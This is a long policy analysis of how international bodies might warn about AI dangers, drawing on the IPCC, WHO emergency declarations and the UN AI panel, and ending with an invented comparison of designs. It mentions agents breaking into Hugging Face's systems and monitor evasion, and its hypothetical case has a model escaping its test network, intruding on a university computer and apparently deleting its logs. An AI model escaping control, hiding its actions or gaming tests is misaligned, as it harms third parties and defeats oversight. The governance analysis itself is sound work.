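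No treaty gives anyone comparable rights over AI. The European Commission's powers over developers are the nearest equivalent, but they apply only to models that fall under EU law. AI inspections would also have to work differently, because a company can copy or delete a model without leaving physical traces like those of uranium. Inspectors could instead compare a developer's list of models and tests with its records of computing use, and ask about any large block of computing that the list did not account for. States took years to build the nuclear system, so for the near future an AI body will probably have to rely on contracts with developers and on national institutes.

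### Publishing too much or too little

Some warnings could help people cause the harm they describe. By 2011 two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. Officials hoped to give the full papers only to people who needed them, but found no workable way to do so in time. The board reversed its advice after the teams revised their work, and both papers appeared in 2012. A warning body should decide in advance who may receive dangerous details.

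Warnings about AI also pose an unusual problem, because AI systems may learn from them. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A body that published a precise account of how an agent had evaded its monitors might teach later agents to do the same.

Software researchers who find a flaw often tell the company privately, give it a fixed period to repair the flaw, and then publish. A warning body could adapt this procedure by sending the full evidence to the developer and the responsible government, telling the public at once what the danger is and how urgent it is, and releasing the method after the repair. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants proposed giving recipients different amounts of detail according to their security clearance or legal duties. They thought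 the general structure of a risk scenario was often more useful to share than its exact figures, which can be more sensitive.

The body should give a reason for each redaction. Keeping pathogen instructions from terrorists is different from keeping a training method from a competitor, although the two can overlap. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions, for example, could cover both commercial advantage and a real concern about speeding up a dangerous race. If the body had to label every redaction, an independent reader could challenge a company that described its trade secrets as hazards.

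Too much secrecy can also make people doubt a warning. On 3 February 2022, US State Department spokesman Ned Price said that Russia was planning to fabricate an attack as an excuse to invade Ukraine. When a reporter asked to see the declassified evidence, Price replied that he had just delivered it. The reporter's doubts were understandable after the faulty US intelligence on Iraq's weapons, but Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later.

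Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to be especially wary of secret evidence in AI. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because their profession has agreed on how to do it, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers may also have trained their models to do well on the tests that exist. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on personal judgement, and other scientists cannot improve the methods if they never see the evidence. This is a strong argument for disclosing evidence by default, though it is weaker in an emergency, when waiting for permission to publish could mean warning too late.

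Secrecy also hides mistakes, as when British officials relied on a report about Iraq that their own weapons analyst could not read. A warning body should therefore challenge a warning more rigorously in internal review if it rests mainly on secret evidence. At least two people who did not help write the warning, including an expert in the subject, should see all the evidence. The warning should state roughly how much of the evidence is secret, what kind of evidence the secret part is, and whether the public evidence alone would cross the alarm threshold.

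The body could also seal its file on the day of the warning and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents. If the original suppliers of the evidence agreed at the start to let the file be opened once it no longer needed to be secret, outsiders could then confirm that the file was unchanged and judge whether the evidence had justified the warning. This would let the public check the body's record over time, though it would not convince a doubtful minister on the day of the warning.

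## National interests in appointments, funding and withdrawal

The governments that decide which secrets to share with a warning body also write its mandate, choose its members and fund it, and any of them can leave. A state that fears an unwelcome warning therefore has several chances to prevent it before anyone drafts it. The state's influence at each point depends on the body's design.

| Pressure point | Assessment committee | Warning staff | Multinational consensus assessment |
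|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sponsors can put a subject off limits | Sponsors can keep a danger off the staff's watch list | Governments can leave a subject out of the outline |
| Members and chair | With about ten seats, one pliable member matters, and a pliable chair matters more | The head of the staff is the obvious target | One author among hundreds matters little, but states can campaign over the chair |
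| Money | A few sponsors pay, and each can threaten to stop | One donor could pay for everything and then expect a say | If the budget needs consensus, any state can hold it up |
| Host of the secretariat | The host may employ the people who write the drafts | The host can refuse visas to analysts | The host matters less, because authors work in their own countries |
| Evidence | Members can withhold what their agencies know | A government can tell its companies not to answer questions | Authors rely on published work, so they need little from governments but learn of dangers late |
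| Text | A state's member can argue and add a dissent note | States have no formal say | Delegates can block a sentence |
| Withdrawal | The committee loses a large share of its expertise | The staff loses data and perhaps money but can still warn | The text no longer speaks for every major government |

### The 117–2 vote

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel by consensus in August 2025. The United States demanded a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting but let the panel resolution pass, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later the United States did object, and at its request the Assembly held a recorded vote on the panel's 40 proposed members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly voted 117 in favour and two against, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine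 abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

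The panel cannot regulate or prescribe policy, but it presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss the subject. The United States objected to that meeting as well as to the panel. A government that expects a body's warnings to be used to argue for regulation has a reason to oppose that body.

Among the supporters, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. China's own delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The European Union and its partners stressed scientific excellence and independence. Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Russia and most American allies also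 voted in favour.

None of the supporters in the UN's summary mentioned warning. Their priorities matter because whoever sets a body's agenda can direct it away from a danger without disputing any evidence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the first Global Dialogue in July. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few AI researchers can reasonably want capacity-building, but a panel that took its topics from governments might spend less time on loss of control.

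The UN panel chooses the subjects of its own briefs. In August, Tanner and colleagues listed the planned subjects as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the members published a brief on loss of control before any of these. At the IPCC, governments would have had to approve the subject and the outline.

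The Assembly voted on the members as a single list, which limits any state's power to block an individual. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank, but it could not remove him from the list. Two Americans sit on the panel although their government voted against it. Reappointment is the weak point because it gives members an incentive to avoid offending governments. Their terms end in February 2029, and anyone who wants another term will need the support of the secretary-general and the Assembly. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

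### Robert Watson and the chair of the IPCC

Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist who worked at the World Bank, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke forcefully about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. An environmental group obtained the memo and released it in April 2002. That month the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and governments elected him by 76 votes to Watson's 49.

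The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil decided the result. The United States had one vote, and many developing countries wanted the first chair from a developing country. The change of chair also did not obviously soften the IPCC's findings. Former vice-president Al Gore accused the administration of choosing a candidate who would drag his feet, but the next major report, in 2007, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". Hundreds of authors had written the report and many governments had approved its summary, so the chair had limited control over its contents.

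A similar campaign could do more damage to an AI body. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say on its content, and a warning staff depends on its head to decide when to send an alarm. Both designs need to protect the person in charge more carefully than the IPCC does. The rules could give that person one fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct, after an independent panel has heard the case.

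### The American exit from the IPCC

The United States later left the IPCC. In February 2025, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, the Trump administration prevented an American delegation from attending an IPCC meeting in China. It also stopped funding the organisation and nominated no authors for the next reports. In January 2026, it formally announced that it was withdrawing from more than 60 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC answered that participation is voluntary and open to all UN members "with or without a formal announcement", so the United States can return.

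Nearly two years after the boycott began, the IPCC is still preparing all its planned reports. About 18 per cent of its authors had been American, and Benjamin Horton, a climate scientist in Singapore, told The Japan Times (2025) when the boycott began, "Without the U.S., the IPCC fails." Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* reports that five Americans are helping to write a report on cities due in 2027, and that philanthropic money pays for their travel to meetings. China, India and Brazil have supplied many more authors than before.

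The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year in voluntary contributions, and e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the gap left by the United States at $2 million. The IPCC has been covering the gap from its reserves, and a few rich countries could easily replace the money.

The states that stayed in the IPCC caused a worse crisis by disagreeing over when to publish its next three main reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that resisted this timeline. They argued that a slower schedule would allow more rigorous work and wider participation. Governments failed to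 settle the question at six meetings in nearly three years.

The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries thought particular spending plans favoured one timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes a Chilean delegate, Fabrice Lambert, as saying that without an agreed budget the secretariat would not have been allowed to spend even the money it already had. At an online meeting in early December, less than a month before the deadline, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable again. Fewer than ten African countries were able to join the meeting, according to a negotiator from Chad.

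An AI body could avoid this problem with a rule that last year's budget continues until members agree on a new one. Without such a rule, a state that objected to one warning could put the whole organisation at risk by refusing to approve the budget.

The IPCC's survival is only moderately reassuring for AI. An interviewee in *US Leaves Top Climate Science Body* (2026) doubted that the IPCC would have survived a US exit in the same way in 1995 or 2001, because it then relied on a handful of countries for scientists and political support. The international AI bodies are younger than the IPCC was then. Nobody can measure an unreleased AI model from abroad, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures and ice without US help, although they will miss American data and climate models.

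### Who pays for and hosts the AI bodies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists four donors in its July report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation set up by the founder of eBay. Spain also hosted the panel's first in-person meeting. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, so neither can punish the panel by cancelling a donation, but both can still affect it indirectly through the UN budget. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), a sceptical article from an American free-market think tank, points out that all UN activities depend on money from member states, above all the United States. The panel's secretariat and drafting staff work for UN offices that a general budget cut could shrink.

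Three governments and one foundation are a narrow funding base. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no one can link a government's money to a particular piece of work. Limiting each donor's share would also help. If no donor could give more than a fifth of the budget, and the body held a fifth of a year's spending in reserve, it would have a year to replace its largest donor if that donor left.

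The organization that hosts a panel can also influence it, though less visibly. Oweke recalls that governments did not want to give the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on a group of UN agencies that work on AI. The office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway. Tucker and colleagues object that this office promotes its own policies, and they want a firewall between it and the panel's scientific work. The panel now has a partial one. Its editing and drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration, and nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies also helped with the July report.

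The country that hosts a secretariat can decide who enters the country to work there or attend meetings. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who planned to attend the General Assembly in New York. A host with leading AI developers could refuse visas to a rival's engineers, which would hurt a warning staff more than a panel that meets mostly online. A country without a leading developer would have less reason to interfere, but it would probably also lack people who can test frontier models. Britain is a compromise, since it has a strong government testing institute but is not one of the two dominant powers. It already shares the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with a Canadian institute.

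### A body without the United States or China

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent and all other countries together have 10 per cent. The panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the leading models, almost all of which come from the United States and China.

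The United States has already partly withdrawn from this work. It supported the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2025. It commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to endorse the final version, as Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed. The reason is unclear. The report was still published because its writers did not need any government's approval. In July 2026 the United States sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and economic growth at the Global Dialogue, a meeting it had objected to in February.

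China takes part in the UN's work and is also building an alternative. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. If each power comes to favour its own forum, it may see warnings from a rival's forum as partisan.

A body without either power could still warn, using public information and reports from victims of incidents. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so outsiders with enough computing power can test the models without Beijing's permission. Governments elsewhere could act on what they learned, for example by disconnecting hospitals and power companies from a compromised AI service.

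The evidence would often arrive late, though. An American government testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A June 2026 executive order also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access. An international body has no right to those results. The process for deciding which models the scheme covers is classified, so American officials might not even be allowed to say that a particular model had worried them.

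Losing a government as an audience for warnings may matter more. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its most advanced models worldwide, and lifted the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise the order as a discretionary act without a proper legal process, but it shows how quickly the US government can stop an American model everywhere. The European Commission can remove a model only from the European market, and most other governments can do less. If the US government refuses to read a warning about an American system, the warning therefore misses the only recipient that could stop the danger at its source. The same is true of the Chinese government and a Chinese system, except that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

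States can also let the mandate expire for the forum where a panel's reports are discussed. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the UN panel has a three-year term, while the Global Dialogue is authorised to meet only once more, in May 2027. If governments do not renew the Dialogue, the panel could continue to write annual reports without a dedicated meeting at which to present them.

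### Pressure from companies

Companies can pressure a warning body directly or through their home governments, as the ExxonMobil lobbyist tried to do in 2001. AI developers are better placed to do this than oil companies were, because they hold much of the evidence about their own products and employ many of the people who can interpret it. Oil companies did not control temperature measurements.

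The UN panel members who work for large American technology companies serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from anyone, but their employers' interests could still influence them. AEI describes one useful safeguard, a panel rule that no more than two members may share an affiliation. This stops a single company from filling many seats but does not address interests that the whole industry shares, such as avoiding expensive safety tests.

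Company leaders also have growing access to heads of government. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms joined G7 leaders at a working lunch in June 2026. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members that includes presidents, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its stated priority is to help people who are still offline, and there is no sign that it has interfered with any assessment. But chief executives who regularly meet a president can dispute a warning in person, while the scientists who wrote it usually lack that access.

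Industry can influence each of the three designs in a different way. A committee may depend on members who want to work in the industry later. A warning staff that gets its data through contracts with developers could lose access after issuing a warning they dislike. It should therefore ask all the leading developers for the same terms and the same expiry date, and publish the name of any that refuse to renew. In a multinational consensus assessment, companies can lobby delegates from countries that hope for investment or data centres.

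The pressure that comes with direct funding from developers would be the easiest to avoid. Governments that want the industry to pay can charge developers a compulsory fee based on revenue and pass the money to the body without disclosing what each developer paid. Philanthropic money also needs checking, because many large foundations owe their wealth to technology. Tucker and colleagues see an awkward contrast between the UN panel's concern about concentrated power and its reliance on three rich governments and a fund of this kind.

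### Should states have a say at all?

Oweke makes the best case for giving governments influence. Governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities and understand their circumstances, and experts who work in isolation may produce findings that nobody uses. During the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries asked for a modest role in guiding its administration and more influence over nominations, but richer countries rejected any channel for government influence. If a country doesn't build frontier models and can't test them, a say in the panel may be its only way to draw attention to the harms it faces.

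Tucker and colleagues would insulate the panel from states as well as companies, because its value depends on being independent of the interests it assesses. The IPCC's 2014 approval meeting in Berlin, where delegates removed inconvenient findings, supports their view. But insulation cannot make a government respond to what the panel publishes. The UN panel is free to publish what it likes, yet the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against appointing its members.

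These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because states can feel that the body serves them without having power over its warnings. They could help choose which dangers it monitors and question its experts in public, but have no say in individual findings or in who keeps their job afterwards.

The American objection is harder to accommodate because it concerns the whole project. AEI's article makes the objection more fully, arguing that bodies that depend on consensus among states are too slow for a technology that changes this fast, that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, and that those resolutions would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulled out. AEI still gives the UN some credit for achieving imperfect cooperation.

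The UN panel produced its first report quickly, which partly answers the complaint that such a body would be too slow. A body that only warns does not need enforcement powers. However, a great power could still pull out, and no rule about budgets or appointments can fix that.

A clearer separation between warning and regulation might bring the United States back. A government can reject any UN role in setting rules for AI and still want to know if an AI agent is spreading through its banks' computer systems. It would have more reason to listen to a body that reported to national security or cybersecurity officials than to one that presented its findings at the start of a conference on governance. Such a body would disappoint some of the 117 states that voted for the panel, because many of them want a role in governing AI as well as warnings about its dangers.

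## Combined designs tested on one case

A warning staff can act quickly, but its warnings are easy to dismiss. Government approval makes an assessment hard to dismiss but takes time. Some designers have tried to get both advantages by dividing the work. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has run such a combined system for almost two decades.

### How WHO declares an emergency

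Governments negotiated the International Health Regulations, which require them to report dangerous outbreaks. A country that detects an urgent outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. It must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

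WHO's director-general then asks a committee of experts for advice. The director-general chooses the members and must include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. That country may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. The director-general alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", and no government has a veto.

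On 22 January 2020 the committee met by teleconference to discuss a new coronavirus in Wuhan, China. WHO (2020) reported that the committee's members "expressed divergent views". The director-general reconvened them the next day to hear from Chinese officials, who reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. Several members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, because the rules gave them a "restrictive and binary" choice between the highest alert and no alert. They asked WHO to consider an intermediate level.

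The committee met again on 30 January. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), China by then had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly fourteen times as many as a week earlier, and 18 other countries had a total of 83. This time the members agreed, and the director-general declared an emergency the same day. He could legally have declared one on 23 January against their advice.

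The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in *COVID-19* (2023), the main later review, that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel found the alert system too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It also thought WHO had been too cautious in what it told governments. WHO had said that the virus might be passing between people, when it could have advised governments to assume so until the evidence showed otherwise.

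The committee's split delayed the alarm by eight days, but governments then wasted much more time. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month". Many countries took no concerted action until after 11 March, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, a term the regulations did not define. That was 41 days after the declaration. A better committee would not have solved either of the problems the panel blamed for the delay: most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" looked less burdensome than acting.

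### A new level at the wrong end

WHO's member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). The committee had asked for a lower level of alert, but governments added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), this alert applies only to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a coordinated international response across the whole of government and society.

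Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, explain that the new level answered complaints that WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic, but they consider its legal effects largely uncertain. It might help in a situation like February 2020, when governments seemed to be waiting for a stronger warning, but not in one like that January, when experts hesitated because the only alarm they had was the highest one. An AI body will often have to warn on thin evidence, so it needs a lower level more than a higher one.

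WHO used the new rules in May 2026, after an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Congolese health ministry announced laboratory confirmation on 15 May (WHO, 2026). On 17 May, before convening the committee, the director-general declared an emergency but ruled out a pandemic emergency. Even before the amendments, the regulations let him declare an emergency without first convening the committee if the affected countries agreed that there was one. The committee met two days later and agreed with him (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

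WHO moved quickly, which led to one small mistake in its declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The declaration originally listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa that later tested negative. WHO replaced the sentence and printed the old wording in a note at the end. This is a good way for any body that warns early to correct its mistakes.

The fast declaration did not stop the disease. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths, and names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Detection had also been late, and a warning body cannot warn of a danger until someone has noticed it. When WHO declared the emergency, officials already suspected 246 cases and 80 deaths in one Congolese province.

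To work for AI, WHO's system would need one large change: developers would also have to report incidents. Health ministries usually learn of an outbreak from their own hospitals, and laboratories abroad can test samples of the virus. But when an incident involves an unreleased AI model, the developer may be the only one who knows about it, so requiring only governments to report would achieve little. Countries have a reason to stay quiet in both cases, since an outbreak can reduce their trade and tourism, and an AI incident can reduce sales of a leading product.

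### Three proposals for AI

The early proposals for AI bodies borrowed more from climate science than from public health. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. Its main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation, but scientists would predominate in its working groups. They wanted the experts clearly separated from policymakers with national interests to defend. The commission would also organise conferences and publish research agendas, because there was too little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to review.

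Ho and his colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, had doubts about their own idea. Climate scientists belong to a mature discipline that can resist political pressure, but no such discipline existed for AI risk. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that less formal advisory panels might respond faster.

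A few months later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, took inspiration from the IPCC but put more weight on independence from governments. Their panel would cover only safety and security. It would begin as a purely fact-finding body and estimate when AI systems might reach particular technological milestones. It would have no regulatory power and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. Two of the proposal's seven signatories, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI developers at the time. They were well placed to know what would persuade companies to cooperate, but they also had an obvious interest in a panel that could not force companies to do so.

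*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment published after an expert workshop, argues that no single institution could do the job. Including every country makes a body slower, and a wide range of topics gives its members more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest evidence, much of which belongs to companies. The paper therefore recommends two assessments. The UN would run one with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC, and it would cover benefits as well as risks over a cycle of several years. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI.

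They suggested three possible hosts for the scientists' report: the network of national AI safety institutes, which faced an uncertain future; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which was somewhat exclusive; and the International Science Council, which had weaker funding. The two assessments could share advisers or staff and have joint events, but too close a connection might slow the scientists down.

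### What governments have built since

The scientists' half of the Carnegie plan largely exists in the *International AI Safety Report*, although a British government institute still shares its secretariat.

For the UN's half, the General Assembly instead created a panel of experts in August 2025, and no government approves the panel's text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and forgo the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. Scientists now lead two assessments, with one chair in common, and neither has the kind of government-approved summary that the IPCC produces.

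So far the warning looks half right. The panel's brief on loss of control was fairly blunt, which is evidence against dilution. The United States voted against the panel's members, which supports the worry about legitimacy, but it objected to any UN role in governing AI and might have disliked an IPCC-style body just as much.

Detailed information from companies is the part of the 2023 panel proposal most useful for warning, but it is mostly missing. The exception is the EU panel, which has a route to it through the Commission.

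Newer proposals try to fill some of the gaps. The Oxford plan of April 2025 would have given states a vote on the experts' text. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, an article by a UN University researcher, describes how national institutes could assess AI risks at home and report to the UN panel, much as governments report epidemic risks to WHO. This would use local knowledge and cost the UN little, but according to the article, some reports are likely to be late, incomplete or of poor quality. The reports would also be periodic self-assessments, which are very different from a call within 24 hours of an emergency.

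### A model leaves its test environment

An invented case shows how these pieces might work together. A developer is testing a new model's hacking skills on a closed network. Its engineers discover that the model has escaped the network, run commands on a computer at a foreign university and apparently deleted the records of what it did, and they stop it. The testing institute of the developer's home government later reproduces the escape but not the deletion.

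The home government says the incident was a network fault that the developer has repaired, while the university's government says it is a sign that other companies' tests could go wrong in the same way. Seven in ten experts put the chance that another model under test will do serious damage within three months at 3 per cent, and the other three in ten put it at 20 per cent.

The timings are assumptions. Each one has a precedent, though some of the precedents are loose.

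| Step | Assumed time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the incident | 3 days after discovering it | New York's 72-hour limit, in force from January 2027 |
| The institute tests the model | 7 days | WHO's committee waited a week for more evidence in January 2020; no close AI precedent |
| A staff checks a report and sends an alert | 2 days | WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency two days after laboratory confirmation |
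| A committee holds its next meeting | 7 days at most | Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee meets weekly |
| A divided committee reaches agreement | 8 days | WHO's committee, 22 to 30 January 2020 |
| Experts from many countries write a text | 67 days | The UN panel's brief after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| Governments approve the text | 14 days | IPCC approval meetings last a week or two |
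| An urgent committee gives advice | 2 days | WHO's committee met two days after the 2026 declaration |
| The home government responds to a planned warning | 2 days | WHO and an affected country have 48 hours to agree |

**The committee** has ten members, each from a different government's testing institute or security service. The home government tells them nothing until day 10, when its own institute has finished. The members discuss a draft on day 17 and disagree. The home government's member has read the developer's logs but may show the others only a summary, so the members most worried about the incident cannot check whether the logs support their concerns. They settle on a text on day 25, with a dissent note from three members on its front page.

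**The warning staff** has a contract with the developer and receives the report on day 3. Its analysts took the job because they worry about AI risks, and they put the chance of serious damage at 10 per cent. On day 5 they send an alert to the home government, the university's government and the other leading developers. The alert repeats the developer's belief that the model hid evidence of its actions. When the institute fails to reproduce this on day 10, the staff issues a correction, and the home government calls the whole alert hasty. The analysts were right about the escape, but people are no longer discussing it.

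**The multinational consensus assessment** uses only public evidence, so drafting starts on day 10, when the institute publishes its findings. The draft is ready on day 77 and goes to an approval meeting. The home government objects to any sentence that identifies the developer or the country, and the university's government objects to the word "minor". The delegates delete those sentences and the word, then approve the text on day 91, when the three months the experts were asked about are almost over. This timetable is optimistic, since the IPCC normally takes years.

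**The hybrid** borrows WHO's division of labour. Developers must report incidents to a small staff. Ten independent experts advise, and the head of the staff decides when to warn. Governments can comment on a warning but cannot edit it. They also approve a broad assessment every year or two, which covers the incident among many other topics.

On day 5, the staff sends a confidential alert, marked as provisional, that attributes the claim about hidden tracks to the developer. On day 12, after the institute has reported, the experts read the logs in a secure room and hear from both governments. Each expert writes down a probability before the discussion and may revise it afterwards. The home government then has two days to respond to the planned warning, but it cannot delay publication. The head publishes the warning on day 14, with both governments' views and all ten estimates, which have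 a mean of about 8 per cent.

The warning asks governments to decide by day 16 whether developers must disconnect such tests from the internet. A government that declines must explain why in writing within 48 hours. WHO's similar 48-hour rule applies to action instead, requiring countries to justify measures that significantly disrupt international travel or trade. Given how slowly many governments responded to COVID-19 in February 2020, it seems at least as important to make governments explain why they are doing too little.

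| | Assessment committee | Warning staff | Multinational consensus assessment | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | Day 25 | Day 5 | Day 91 | Day 5 in confidence, day 14 in public |
| Who sees the evidence | One member sees the logs, nine see a summary | The staff | Everyone sees the public part, nobody sees the rest | The staff and ten experts |
| Minority view | Dissent note from three members | The staff attaches major objections from outside | Disappears from the approved text | All ten estimates published |
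| What the sentence says | "A model under test reached an outside computer. Serious damage from another such incident within three months is very unlikely." | "A model under test broke into a university's computer and hid its tracks. There is a 10 per cent chance of serious damage from another such incident within three months." | "AI models have sometimes acted outside their test environments, and developers are improving their safeguards." | "A model under test broke into a university's computer. Ten experts put the chance of serious damage from another such incident within three months at 3 to 20 per cent." |
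| Who must answer | Nobody, unless governments promised to reply | Nobody | Nobody, though no government can disown the text | Any government that declines to act |

A government with an alarm threshold of 5 per cent would act on the hybrid's mean of 8 per cent, but probably not on the committee's "very unlikely".

The comparison favours the hybrid partly because it assumes that governments have agreed to a strong set of rules. If the committee had also heard on day 3, it could have published on day 18, only four days after the hybrid's public warning. If the developer had told nobody for 90 days, roughly as long as Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach, the staff could not have sent its first alert until day 92. That is 87 days later than it did, a delay about as long as the gap between the fastest and slowest designs. Governments that could win only one concession from developers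 should therefore ask for prompt reporting, whichever design they choose.

### Where the hybrid could fail

A combined system produces more messages, and readers may mistake them for more evidence. Within a year or two, governments could hear about this one incident from the staff, the ten experts, the approved assessment, the home government's institute and the UN panel. The EU's panel might also send a qualified alert, if the law covered an unreleased model. All of them would rely on the same developer's logs and the same institute's test. The shared advisers and staff that Pouget and colleagues suggest would help the bodies coordinate but make them less independent of one another. Giving each incident a reference number, and requiring senders to state what new evidence each message contains, would partly address the problem.

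The messages may also contradict each other, or seem to. In the invented case, the staff says 10 per cent on day 5, and the experts' estimates average 8 per cent nine days later. These figures are close, and the experts had more information, but the home government could still announce that scientists had corrected an alarmist staff. The claim would have some basis, because seven of the ten experts said 3 per cent.

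A single body can send a mixed message even without a rival to contradict it, as WHO did in 2020. It declared its highest level of alarm and, in the same statement, recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. Six weeks later it used the word "pandemic", and many governments treated that as the real alarm. The hybrid's staff and experts should therefore use one scale of alert levels, including a low level for suspicions, and publish the current level in one place. Whoever changes the level should say whether the evidence has changed or the experts have judged the same evidence differently.

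The worst outcome would be for the governments that own the body to disown a warning. If the home government persuaded its allies that the staff had gone too far, they could "note" the day 14 warning rather than endorse it, as four oil-producing countries insisted on doing with an IPCC report in 2018. They could then approve a much milder sentence in the next broad assessment. A minister who wanted to do nothing would quote the milder sentence, and developers might start to delay their reports to a staff that looked weak.

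WHO's director-general has some protection against this, because the regulations that governments wrote explicitly give that one official the power to declare an emergency. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an mpox emergency although his committee opposed it nine to six, and the declaration stood. The head of an AI warning staff would need equally explicit authority in the founding agreement, which should also bar governments from withdrawing or rewriting a warning. It should let them publish a disagreement but require them to include their own estimate and reasons.

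The experts also protect the staff, but only when a fair number of them share the staff's concern. If the head issues a warning that most of the experts advised against, the body should immediately publish how many experts were on each side, and ask outsiders to review the decision after a fixed period.
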